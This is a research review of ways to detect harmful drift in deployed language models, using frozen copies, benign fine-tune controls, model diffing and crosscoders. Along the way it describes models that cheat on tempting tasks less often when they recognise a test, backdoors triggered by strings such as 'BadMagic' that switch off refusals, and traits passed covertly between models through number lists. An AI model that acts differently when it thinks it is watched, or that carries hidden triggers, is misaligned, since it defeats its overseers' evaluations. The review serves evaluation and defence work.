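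One control, Ministral-3-14B fine-tuned on secure computer code, had a shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues therefore suspect that some of this model's shift after training on insecure code came from training it on code at all. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation, since the same dataset had little effect on the other seven models. Harmful training also shifted Ministral more than any other model, by 0.565 on average. A benign fine-tune is a sound control only if the training is harmless for that model, which an evaluator can check by comparing the benign fine-tune with the frozen copy.

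Qwen3.8-27B shifted by an average of only 0.001 in the benchmark, but the training seems not to have taught the model even the intended behaviour. When it was trained on false answers to make it hallucinate, its hallucination score didn't change, although six of the other models shifted by 0.48 to 0.995 on the same 23 questions. Perhaps the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. A finding of no drift is weak evidence of resistance unless the training is shown to have changed the behaviour it targeted.

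### How far a model differs from itself

According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, two runs of the same test on one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models.

Kaplan's null test measures this variation. Each version of each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets was zero. Across 40 versions and settings, the self-interest scores of the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6. If the error margins are right, a 95% interval should exclude zero by chance in about two of 40 cases. It did so in two cases for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests. Ten such cases would have shown that the intervals were too narrow and that the test would often report drift where there was none.

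Kaplan also worked out where the noise in the self-interest comparisons came from:

| Source | Share of the variability |
|---|---|
| The judge labelling the same reply differently | 2–16% |
| The models' random sampling | 73–96% |
| Real differences between versions that vary from question to question | 0–25% |

A more consistent judge would therefore barely improve precision, while more questions would.

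Extra wordings of the same question help less than new questions, because a model that fails one wording will probably fail the others. Kaplan treats each question, rather than each reply, as one piece of evidence. Ignoring the similarity between wordings would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a larger error in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the correct variance was about nine times as large.

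### Why pairing by question helps

Subtracting a control's score from the fine-tuned model's score removes the noise the two share, as it does when comparing a patient's two eyes. If both models answer the same questions, this removes noise from question difficulty but not from the random sampling of each model's answers.

Miller separates these sources of noise. Let x be a model's average score on a question if it answered many times, and σ² the variance of its individual answers around that average. If models A and B each answer n questions K times, the difference between their overall scores has variance

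[Var(x_A − x_B) + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K] / n.

Pairing makes the first term smaller when both models find the same questions hard. If there is no sampling noise and both models' scores vary equally from question to question, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a cut of a third, but the formula gives a half.)

If the deployed model hasn't changed since its frozen copy was saved, x_A and x_B are equal on every question, so the first term is zero. Only the sampling noise remains, and the evaluator can reduce it by asking each question more times. The table shows the variance multiplied by n for two identical models, using Miller's assumption that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions.

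| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Same questions for both | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Pairing alone cuts the variance by a third, and repeated answers alone cut it by three-fifths. Together they cut it by more than nine-tenths.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern on a test of 164 programming problems. Two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

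Wang also compared two models in training that had started from the same saved weights. On a software engineering test, the noise from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the noise from the models' varying answers. Pairing removes so much of the question noise here because the models are so alike, which suggests it should also work well with a frozen copy. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the figures may differ for questions about a model's behaviour.

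Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce sampling noise with less compute. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and can turn a question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time into one that it always gets right. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions.

### The smallest drift the test can detect

Kaplan reports a minimum detectable drift for each comparison. This is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It equals 2.8 standard errors because a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and a true change 0.84 standard errors above that threshold will be measured below it only 20% of the time.

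| Model | Usual share of aligned replies on self-interest | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | About 95% | About 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | About 85% | 6.5–8 points |
| Llama | About 63% | 8–11 points |

The differences arise mainly because a yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about five times as large at 63% as at 95%. To detect a 5-point drift in the two noisier cases, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. On harmful requests, the test could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

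Many reported rates of emergent misalignment are below 1%. Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Some studies, however, draw all their replies from eight questions.

These limits don't account for variation between server instances (separately started copies of the serving system). When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different instances, its self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect with reasoning on. Some of Kaplan's comparisons with reasoning on spanned different instances, so a 3-point difference in those isn't evidence of drift. It is safest to run the model and its control side by side on the same server, as Kaplan did in the other main comparisons.

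### A change that reasoning hides

The most surprising result is in Qwen's reasoning. The table shows how far self-interest drifted relative to the matched benign fine-tune. Its bottom row shows the shift in an internal reading associated with seeking power, as a percentage of the shift in the model trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
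| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's drift with reasoning on was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. With the same weights and reasoning off, the drift was 30.4 points. On medical questions outside the training data, this model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

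The comparison with reasoning on used a matched control and paired questions, and its 90% interval ruled out a drift of more than about 3 points, leaving aside differences between servers. It still missed a large change in the weights, because the change hardly showed when Kaplan ran both models with reasoning on. A pupil that can't move poses a similar problem, since it can match the healthy one at a certain brightness. This parallel is an inference, but both cases call for testing under more than one condition. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a change hidden in one setting can surface in ordinary use.

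A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, drift was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning, although Kaplan usually had to cut the model off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some drift, but less.

Kaplan found no sign that the model was planning to misbehave and then concealing it. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in under 2% of replies. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training. Reasoning brings every version close to 100% aligned, which limits how much their scores can differ, although this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

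The way Kaplan handled unfinished replies may also have hidden some drift. If the model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When the model instead had to answer after at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a drift of 4.4 points was detectable at 75% harmful.

Domingues and colleagues switched reasoning off in every model that had it. This avoids the problem, but their benchmark may overstate how badly the models would behave with reasoning on.

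### What internal readings add

Kaplan took the internal readings from the model's activations on the prompt, before the model began reasoning. These readings rose steadily with the harmful share, so they would have revealed the change that Qwen's reasoning hid.

However, training on correct advice also moved the power-seeking reading, about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it. The model's behaviour on self-interest didn't get worse after that harmless training, so an evaluator who compared the readings with those of a frozen copy would have raised a false alarm. Comparing them with a matched benign fine-tune instead removes the movement caused by training itself, regardless of content.

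One benign fine-tune may not be enough for a precise comparison. When Kaplan repeated a fine-tune on the same data with a different random seed, some readings changed by about 20% of the full shift. Different test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. More prompts would add little precision, so an evaluator would have to repeat the fine-tune several times.

### Harmful examples in the conversation

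Kaplan also tested whether harmful content could cause drift without any training. The unmodified Qwen received 100 medical exchanges before each question, written as though it had given the answers. The answers were all harmful in one condition and all correct in the control. This control is stricter than a fresh instance with an empty context because both conditions include the same kind of conversation.

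With reasoning on, the harmful examples changed the self-interest score by less than 1 point, and the 90% interval ruled out a change of more than 2.5. Qwen also gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it answered. But it left another 46 unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened with the correct examples. The true rate of harmful answers could therefore be as high as 19%, on the extreme assumption that all 46 missing answers would have been harmful.

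*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful examples in a prompt do cause broad misalignment in some models, if the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. Kaplan presented them as the model's own earlier answers, which is close to the first of these framings. Qwen may be less susceptible than those models. Kaplan also ran this experiment only with reasoning on, so Qwen's reasoning may have hidden the effect, as it did after fine-tuning.

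### Whether a fixed judge's errors cancel

If a judge's biases cancel, as Kaplan argues, the judge doesn't have to be more capable than the models it scores. A simple formula shows how far they do cancel. Suppose that a share p of a model's replies is harmful, and that the judge flags a fraction h of the harmful replies and a fraction f of the harmless ones. The share it flags is f + (h − f)p. If p changes from p₀ to p₁, the measured change is

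(h − f)(p₁ − p₀).

The false-alarm rate f cancels as a separate term, but the judge's mistakes still shrink the measured change to h − f times the true change. Kaplan's judge flagged none of a set of correct medical answers and 77% of the harmful ones, so it would report a true rise of 40 points as about 31. If a judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, h − f is zero and it misses the change entirely, which is what Kaplan means by a blind spot.

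The formula also assumes that h and f stay the same when the model changes. The null test can't confirm this, because both sets of answers come from one model. Fine-tuning may affect the judge's accuracy by altering the model's style or making the model misunderstand questions more often.

When a model misunderstood the question, Kaplan's judge had trouble grading the reply but still labelled it aligned or misaligned. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no clear position, the large effects remained but three small ones lost statistical significance. These included the apparent 5-point improvement after training on correct advice and a difference between server instances, which shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. The judge's errors therefore seem to cancel well enough for measuring large drifts, but not drifts of a few points.

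Domingues and colleagues scored every reply with two judges from different companies. The judges ranked the eight models in the same order, and their average shifts for any model differed by at most 0.028. But judges that agree can still make the same mistakes. On deception, the behaviour that shifted most in nine of the 13 datasets, their agreement with a human annotator was only 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human check covered only about 22 replies per behaviour and deliberately included difficult ones, so it gives only a rough idea of the judges' accuracy.

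### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the comparison can fail however good the judge is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) say in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. The comparison still has some value if the deployed model and its frozen copy recognise the test equally often and react in the same way, but an update can change both how often the deployed model recognises a test and how it reacts.

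*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how much this can matter. In its experiment, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable received a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called the task part of a benchmark.

| Cheating rate | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

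The newer version cheated 23 points less without the line and 46 points less with it, so an evaluator who used an obvious test would have seen twice the improvement. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because a task built to tempt a model can look like a test even without an announcement. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows a kind of error that remains after subtracting one version's score from the other's.

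Versions also seem to differ in how often awareness of being tested shapes their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits found internal signs of this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

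Two judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Kaplan gives two reasons to think this didn't distort the results. First, the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. Second, Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when its prompt contained the harmful medical examples, and that condition produced no drift.

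The second reason can also be read the opposite way, since suspecting a test may make a model behave well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduces it. But Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

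How often a model says it is being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model had identified them 72% of the time and mentioned its awareness in 11%. An evaluator who compared only these mentions would have wrongly concluded that recognition had fallen.

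Kaplan suggests two defences, internal readings and questions drawn unpredictably from real use, but didn't test them on a model that deliberately hides its drift. Evaluators without access to a model's internals could adapt peralice's design by questioning both the current model and its frozen copy with and without a line about testing. If the gap between the two versions depends on that line, the comparison partly measures how each version reacts to being tested.

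## Copies with a shared training history: what comparison reveals and what it cancels

A frozen copy has the same history as the deployed model up to the day someone saved it, so comparing the two can reveal only what has changed since then. Let s be the rate of harmful answers that both copies owe to their shared history, and d the change in the deployed model's rate since that day. The difference between the deployed model and the copy is then

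(s + d) − s = d.

Suppose the deployed model and its frozen copy get the same 1,000 questions, and each gives harmful answers to 80 of them, or 8%. The measured drift is correctly zero, even though 8% of the deployed model's answers are harmful. If an update later raises the deployed model's rate to 10%, the comparison shows only the 2-point increase. Asking more questions measures the difference more precisely but still doesn't reveal the 8% rate that the two copies shared.

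Comparing individual answers reveals slightly more than comparing totals. Suppose an update fixes 30 of the 80 harmful answers and makes 30 other answers harmful. Both rates are still 8%, but the copies now differ on 60 questions. The comparison still shows no difference on the 50 questions that both copies answer harmfully.

A matched benign fine-tune has the same limitation, because it inherits its parent's faults. Comparing the Suzhou patient's eyes likewise couldn't reveal the dangerous anatomy they shared, although this parallel is an inference.

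### Subtracting what is inside the models

A shared history also lets evaluators compare the insides of two models as well as their answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this internal comparison model diffing. Evaluators look for features or circuits that only one model has, or that the two models use differently. A feature is a property that a model represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. A circuit is a group of components that compute something together.

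Subtraction works here because each activation, or internal number, means roughly the same thing in both copies. Imagine a model with only two activations, one high for French text and one high for angry text. A short fine-tune usually leaves those meanings nearly intact. An unrelated model might store the two properties in the opposite order, so subtracting its activations would compare French with anger.

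Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe a simple method that uses activation differences:

1. Run both models on thousands of ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Record the activations at the first five tokens of each text, where fine-tuning tends to leave its strongest trace.
3. Average each model's activations and subtract one average from the other.
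4. Turn the difference into a ranked list of words, using the part of the model that normally turns activations into the next token.

If fine-tuning has made a model likely to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. An evaluator can also subtract one copy's weights from the other's, find the directions in which the weights changed most, and turn those directions into words.

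### How a crosscoder compares two models

An average difference mixes together everything that fine-tuning has changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of thousands of entries, called latents, each of which ideally stands for one feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain the standard version, which works as follows:

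1. Both models read the same text, and the evaluator records their activations at a middle layer.
2. The crosscoder converts each model's activations into a score for every latent, averages the two sets of scores, and keeps only the highest.
3. From these few latents it reconstructs both models' activations. Each latent has one direction for the original model and another for the fine-tuned model.
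4. Training adjusts the crosscoder until the reconstructions are close to the real activations.
5. The evaluator compares the lengths of each latent's two directions.

If the lengths are a in the original model and b in the fine-tuned one, the ratio is

a / (a + b).

A latent that matters equally to both models has a ratio of 0.5. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced or greatly strengthened the feature.

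Standard crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Only a few latents can be active at once, and training favours the common features that improve reconstruction most. A feature that appears rarely and has a small effect on the activations contributes little to reconstruction, even if it has a large effect on behaviour.

Kassem and colleagues made three changes to correct this. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models, and trained those latents to predict the difference between the models' activations. They also added text written by each model, because the models' own answers reveal what fine-tuning changed.

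Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known quirk. One treated false claims about baking as true, another hid a secret word, and several gave harmful advice. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the most extreme ratios and added or subtracted the corresponding direction while the model was generating text. They counted a success if this changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated the latent matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while older crosscoders succeeded on four to six.

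Some of the latents also worked in the original models. Adding the baking latent made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. Adding a latent associated with harmful advice also made the original model give misaligned answers. The original model therefore already had the capacity for this behaviour, and fine-tuning activated it. An evaluator who looks only for new features in the deployed model could miss this kind of change.

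The ten-out-of-ten result needs some qualification. Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned, and by default they trained the crosscoder partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside evaluator would rarely have. They report similar results without that data. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the effects on unrelated questions were weak and inconsistent.

A null test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every ratio in the part of the dictionary reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. The same test illustrates the limit of all model diffing, because a dangerous feature present in both copies would also have had a ratio of about 0.5.

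### Differences that the crosscoder creates

Two identical copies are an easy case, but crosscoders can report false differences between models that do differ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these false differences to the penalty that many crosscoders use to limit the number of active latents.

Suppose a feature has a direction of length 1 in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two latents that each belong to one model. If the penalty adds up the lengths, it is 2 for both options, so it does little to favor the shared latent. If the penalty instead joins the two directions into one longer list of numbers and takes the length of that list, it is √2, or about 1.41, for the shared latent and still 2 for the separate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the adding version encourages model-specific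 latents, while the joint version produced none in one experiment. The number of apparent differences between the models can therefore depend on the penalty formula.

The size of the dictionary also matters. A shared latent helps reconstruct both models and a model-specific latent only one, so when the dictionary has too few latents, a specific latent has to be active more often to be worth including. In one study, the model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them mixed unrelated meanings. A simulation with known features reproduced this gap in activity with 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450 features.

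Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a feature. Barez and colleagues warn that current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, and they advise treating every feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. Finding a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. Intervening on the latent, as Kassem and colleagues did, is a stronger test of that.

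### Comparing answers without access to the weights

Outsiders can't obtain the activations of most commercial models, but they can search for unexpected differences in the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to pairs of models. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A uses more tables". The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

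They compared this method with a more elaborate one, which feeds both models' answers to a third model and counts how often its internal features become active. The two methods did about equally well on how often the differences they described appeared, how reliably those differences identified the right model, and how interesting they were. The language model's descriptions were more general. It described the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as one that "uses tables to present organized and structured information", whereas the feature method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

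This suits cases like GPT-4o's sycophancy, where the developer had both versions but no test for the trait. An evaluator would still have to notice hypotheses that rarely apply. One of the models Kempf and colleagues studied had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts.

Another model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, but neither method found this hidden trait. Both instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers. The model never stated the assumption in response to the study's prompts, so its answers contained no sign of it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

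### A control that exposes false detections

Access to the internals creates another problem, because fine-tuning leaves traces whether or not it does harm. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied this with backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales when a certain string appeared in the prompt, and another made it comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic". As a control for each backdoor, they trained a matched benign fine-tune like Kaplan's, with the same prompts and trigger but normal answers.

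The best method tested subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's and turns the main changes into a ranking of 72,558 words. A word that named the backdoor's behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. For the whale backdoor, a whale word came first, and no method ranked such words highly for the control. This is good evidence that the method detected the backdoor and not just the prompts.

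Two other apparent successes failed the same check:

- In one version of the BadMagic model, a refusal word came first, as one might expect if the backdoor switched refusals off. The control ranked refusal words just as highly. It had learned to refuse the harmful requests, so the ranking showed only that training had affected refusal.
- A separate method for finding triggers ranked "BadMagic", words about classical music and Elon Musk's name first or second for the backdoors they activated. It ranked them highly for the controls too, because both models had learned to read those words.

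If Petrowitsch and colleagues had compared the suspects only with the original model, which serves as the frozen copy, both results would have looked like detections.

However, the matched control doesn't show whether the method would also flag a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker might use, and the researchers knew about the backdoor when they chose the target words.

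### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

A common parent can also let a trait pass from one model to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another's trait from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

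1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Another copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples without seeing the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

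Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when its default system prompt was used in both training and testing. When the prompt called the model ChatGPT instead, the figure reached 97.9%.

The effect is fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with the default system prompt but tested it without one, the figure was at most 13.1%. There was no effect for dolphins. An evaluator could therefore miss a trait acquired this way if they test the model under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

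### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about small training steps. In simplified form, let u be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training text responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Ju. A student with the original weights trains to close that gap, and one step of training changes its weights by

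v = ηJᵀJu,

where η is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

u · v = η|Ju|².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the text carries any trace of the change, the student moves at least partly in the same direction.

A model with only two weights shows how training on one question can change the answer to another. It answers a number question with w₁ + w₂ and an animal question with 2w₁ + w₂. The teacher and student are copies of this model that start with both weights at 1, so their answers are 2 and 3. Training on the animal question moves the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 1.1, which changes its answers to 2.3 and 3.5. The student trains only on the number question, until it also answers 2.3. Both of its weights rise to 1.15,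 which raises its answer to the animal question to 3.45.

A different student that started with weights of 2 and 0.3 would already answer 2.3 to the number question, so it would have nothing to learn from the teacher, and its answer to the animal question wouldn't change.

Real models have billions of weights and take many steps, so the argument establishes only a tendency. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The teacher's system prompt shifts its activations mainly in one direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared. They also found that a direction that helped a model predict its own biased numbers didn't reliably help it predict another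 model's. OLMo's directions, for example, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

### How closely the models have to match

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must have the same starting weights. More recent experiments contradict this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that matched them to different degrees. They then counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

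| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was far stronger between models that shared starting weights, but it also occurred without them, including between models of different sizes and architectures. The models were small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

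The advantage of a shared origin may be smaller when the student learns from richer data. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train one model from another. With this training, students built from a different model than the teacher's also acquired the preference, and students built from the same model had no consistent advantage.

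The studies' results also conflict on whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

An evaluator who knows the teacher's trait may still look for the wrong trait in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a preference for emerald sometimes made green more likely than emerald. Comparing the student with its frozen parent can help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the student's change in weights, without the data that caused it.

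### When training turns into crossover

Subliminal learning can't affect a frozen copy that nobody trains, because the deployed model's answers don't change the copy's weights. It counts as crossover, in the sense used for eye drops, only when someone trains one of the compared models on the other's output.

A matched benign fine-tune is the control most at risk of picking up the suspect model's traits. Suppose an evaluator trains it on harmless answers written by the suspect model. Filters can remove every harmful sentence and still leave traces of the suspect's traits. If a trait has risen by 20 points in the suspect and the control picks up 5, the comparison shows a rise of only 15. Beta-blockers that reach the untreated eye shrink the measured effect in the same way. Comparing the suspect with the untouched frozen copy would still show all 20 points.

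The copy can also influence the deployed model. A company might use last year's model to write training data for this year's, which would tend to make the new model more like the old one. The similarity would be real, but comparing the two would be a poor way to learn what the other changes in training would have done on their own.

A judge model can pass on a trait to a student model without writing any text that the student reads. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers. The results were scored by a judge that came from the same base model but preferred one animal, and the student trained on those scores. The student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, after correction for the number of tests. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between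 judges with different favourite animals, the transfer disappeared.

The shifts were small, and in several versions the animal the student actually named hardly changed. But Kim and Choi report that students' answers picked up undesirable tendencies from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive replies. They detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges in the other model family they tested. A developer who uses a frozen copy to score answers during further training may therefore pass some of the copy's traits to the model being trained. Using the copy only to evaluate the deployed model avoids this risk, because no training follows.

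### The frozen copy as judge

Related models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for evaluation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options and models choose among them at random, they would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but large, accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

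Models acting as judges can also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise it better, the models also rated it more favourably.

No experiment described here used a frozen copy to judge its own successor, so the consequences are an inference. The likeliest problem is that the copy would miss faults it shares with the deployed model, and so would measure a worsening of those faults less accurately than the appearance of new ones. Suppose all of the deployed model's harmful answers are of a kind the copy also gives, and the copy flags only 20% of them. A true rate of 8% would then be measured as 1.6%. If an update doubled the true rate to 16%, the measured rise would be 1.6 points instead of 8. If the update added 8 points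 of a new kind of harmful answer, and the copy flagged 80% of those, the measured rise would be 6.4 points.

A frozen copy that favors its own style of writing would cause the opposite error, because a mere change of style would look like drift. Suppose the copy adds 4 points out of 100 to any answer that resembles its own. While the deployed model is unchanged, both sets of answers get the bonus and it cancels. If an update makes the deployed model write differently but equally well, its answers lose the bonus and score 4 points lower than the copy's. If the update also improved the answers by 3 points, the comparison would still show a decline of 1 point.

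A null test on one model would reveal neither error. The evaluator needs a judge from another model family and people to check some of the judge's decisions, since models from different families can still give the same wrong answer.

### Standards that keep shared faults visible

To find a fault that both copies have, the evaluator needs a standard without that fault. Consider the model that gives harmful answers to 8% of questions. Suppose 2 percentage points come from web text that nearly every developer uses, 2 from something peculiar to this model's pre-training, and 4 from fine-tuning before release. The table shows what each comparison would find.

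| Standard | Its rate of harmful answers | Measured fault |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy from the day of release | 8% | 0 points |
| Checkpoint saved before fine-tuning | 4% | 4 points |
| Model of different origin | 2% | 6 points |
| Fixed standard of no harmful answers | 0% | 8 points |

An earlier checkpoint, a version saved during training, is easy to obtain if the developer kept it. But outsiders seldom have access to one, and it differs from the released model in ways the developer intended. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning may not answer questions in a usable form. The figure of 4 points also assumes that fine-tuning removed no old faults. If it had removed 3 points of old faults while adding 4 points of new ones, the net difference would be only 1 point.

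A cleaner method that takes more compute is to go back to the checkpoint and train again with one thing changed, such as the suspect data. Barez and colleagues describe research in which runs that fork early in training can settle on different solutions even if they differ only in random noise, while runs that fork later tend to end up closely related. An early fork therefore gives the evaluator a more independent control, but requires repeating more of the training.

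Comparison with a model of different origin reveals faults shared by a whole family of models, but the other model also has faults of its own. If it gave harmful answers to 7% of questions for unrelated reasons, the measured gap would be 1 point, although the two models had only 2 points of faults in common. Some gaps will reflect different policies, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse.

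Comparing unrelated models is also noisier. By the rule for paired eyes, if two related models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, the difference on a question has a standard deviation of about 0.45σ. If unrelated models' scores have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 1.2σ, and evaluators need roughly seven times as many questions to reach the same precision. They also can't use the simplest kinds of model diffing, although crosscoders can compare models with different architectures.

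A fixed standard doesn't depend on another model, so no shared fault cancels. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful, write the questions and check the answers, which may require experts. The judge's errors no longer cancel either. To correct for them, the evaluator can turn the earlier formula round. If a judge flags shares h of the harmful answers, f of the harmless ones and m of all answers, the true rate is

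(m − f) / (h − f).

At the error rates of Kaplan's judge, a true rate of 8% would be measured as about 6%. To find the true rate, an evaluator needs enough answers with reliable human labels to estimate h and f, but doesn't need those labels just to check whether two unchanged copies agree.

Most of this work needn't be repeated with every update. An evaluator can test the copy thoroughly against a fixed standard when saving it, and afterwards measure only how far the deployed model has drifted from it. If the copy's rate was 8% and the deployed model has drifted up 2 points, the deployed model's rate is about 10%. When someone discovers a new kind of fault, the evaluator can test the copy for it to find out whether it was already present when the copy was saved.
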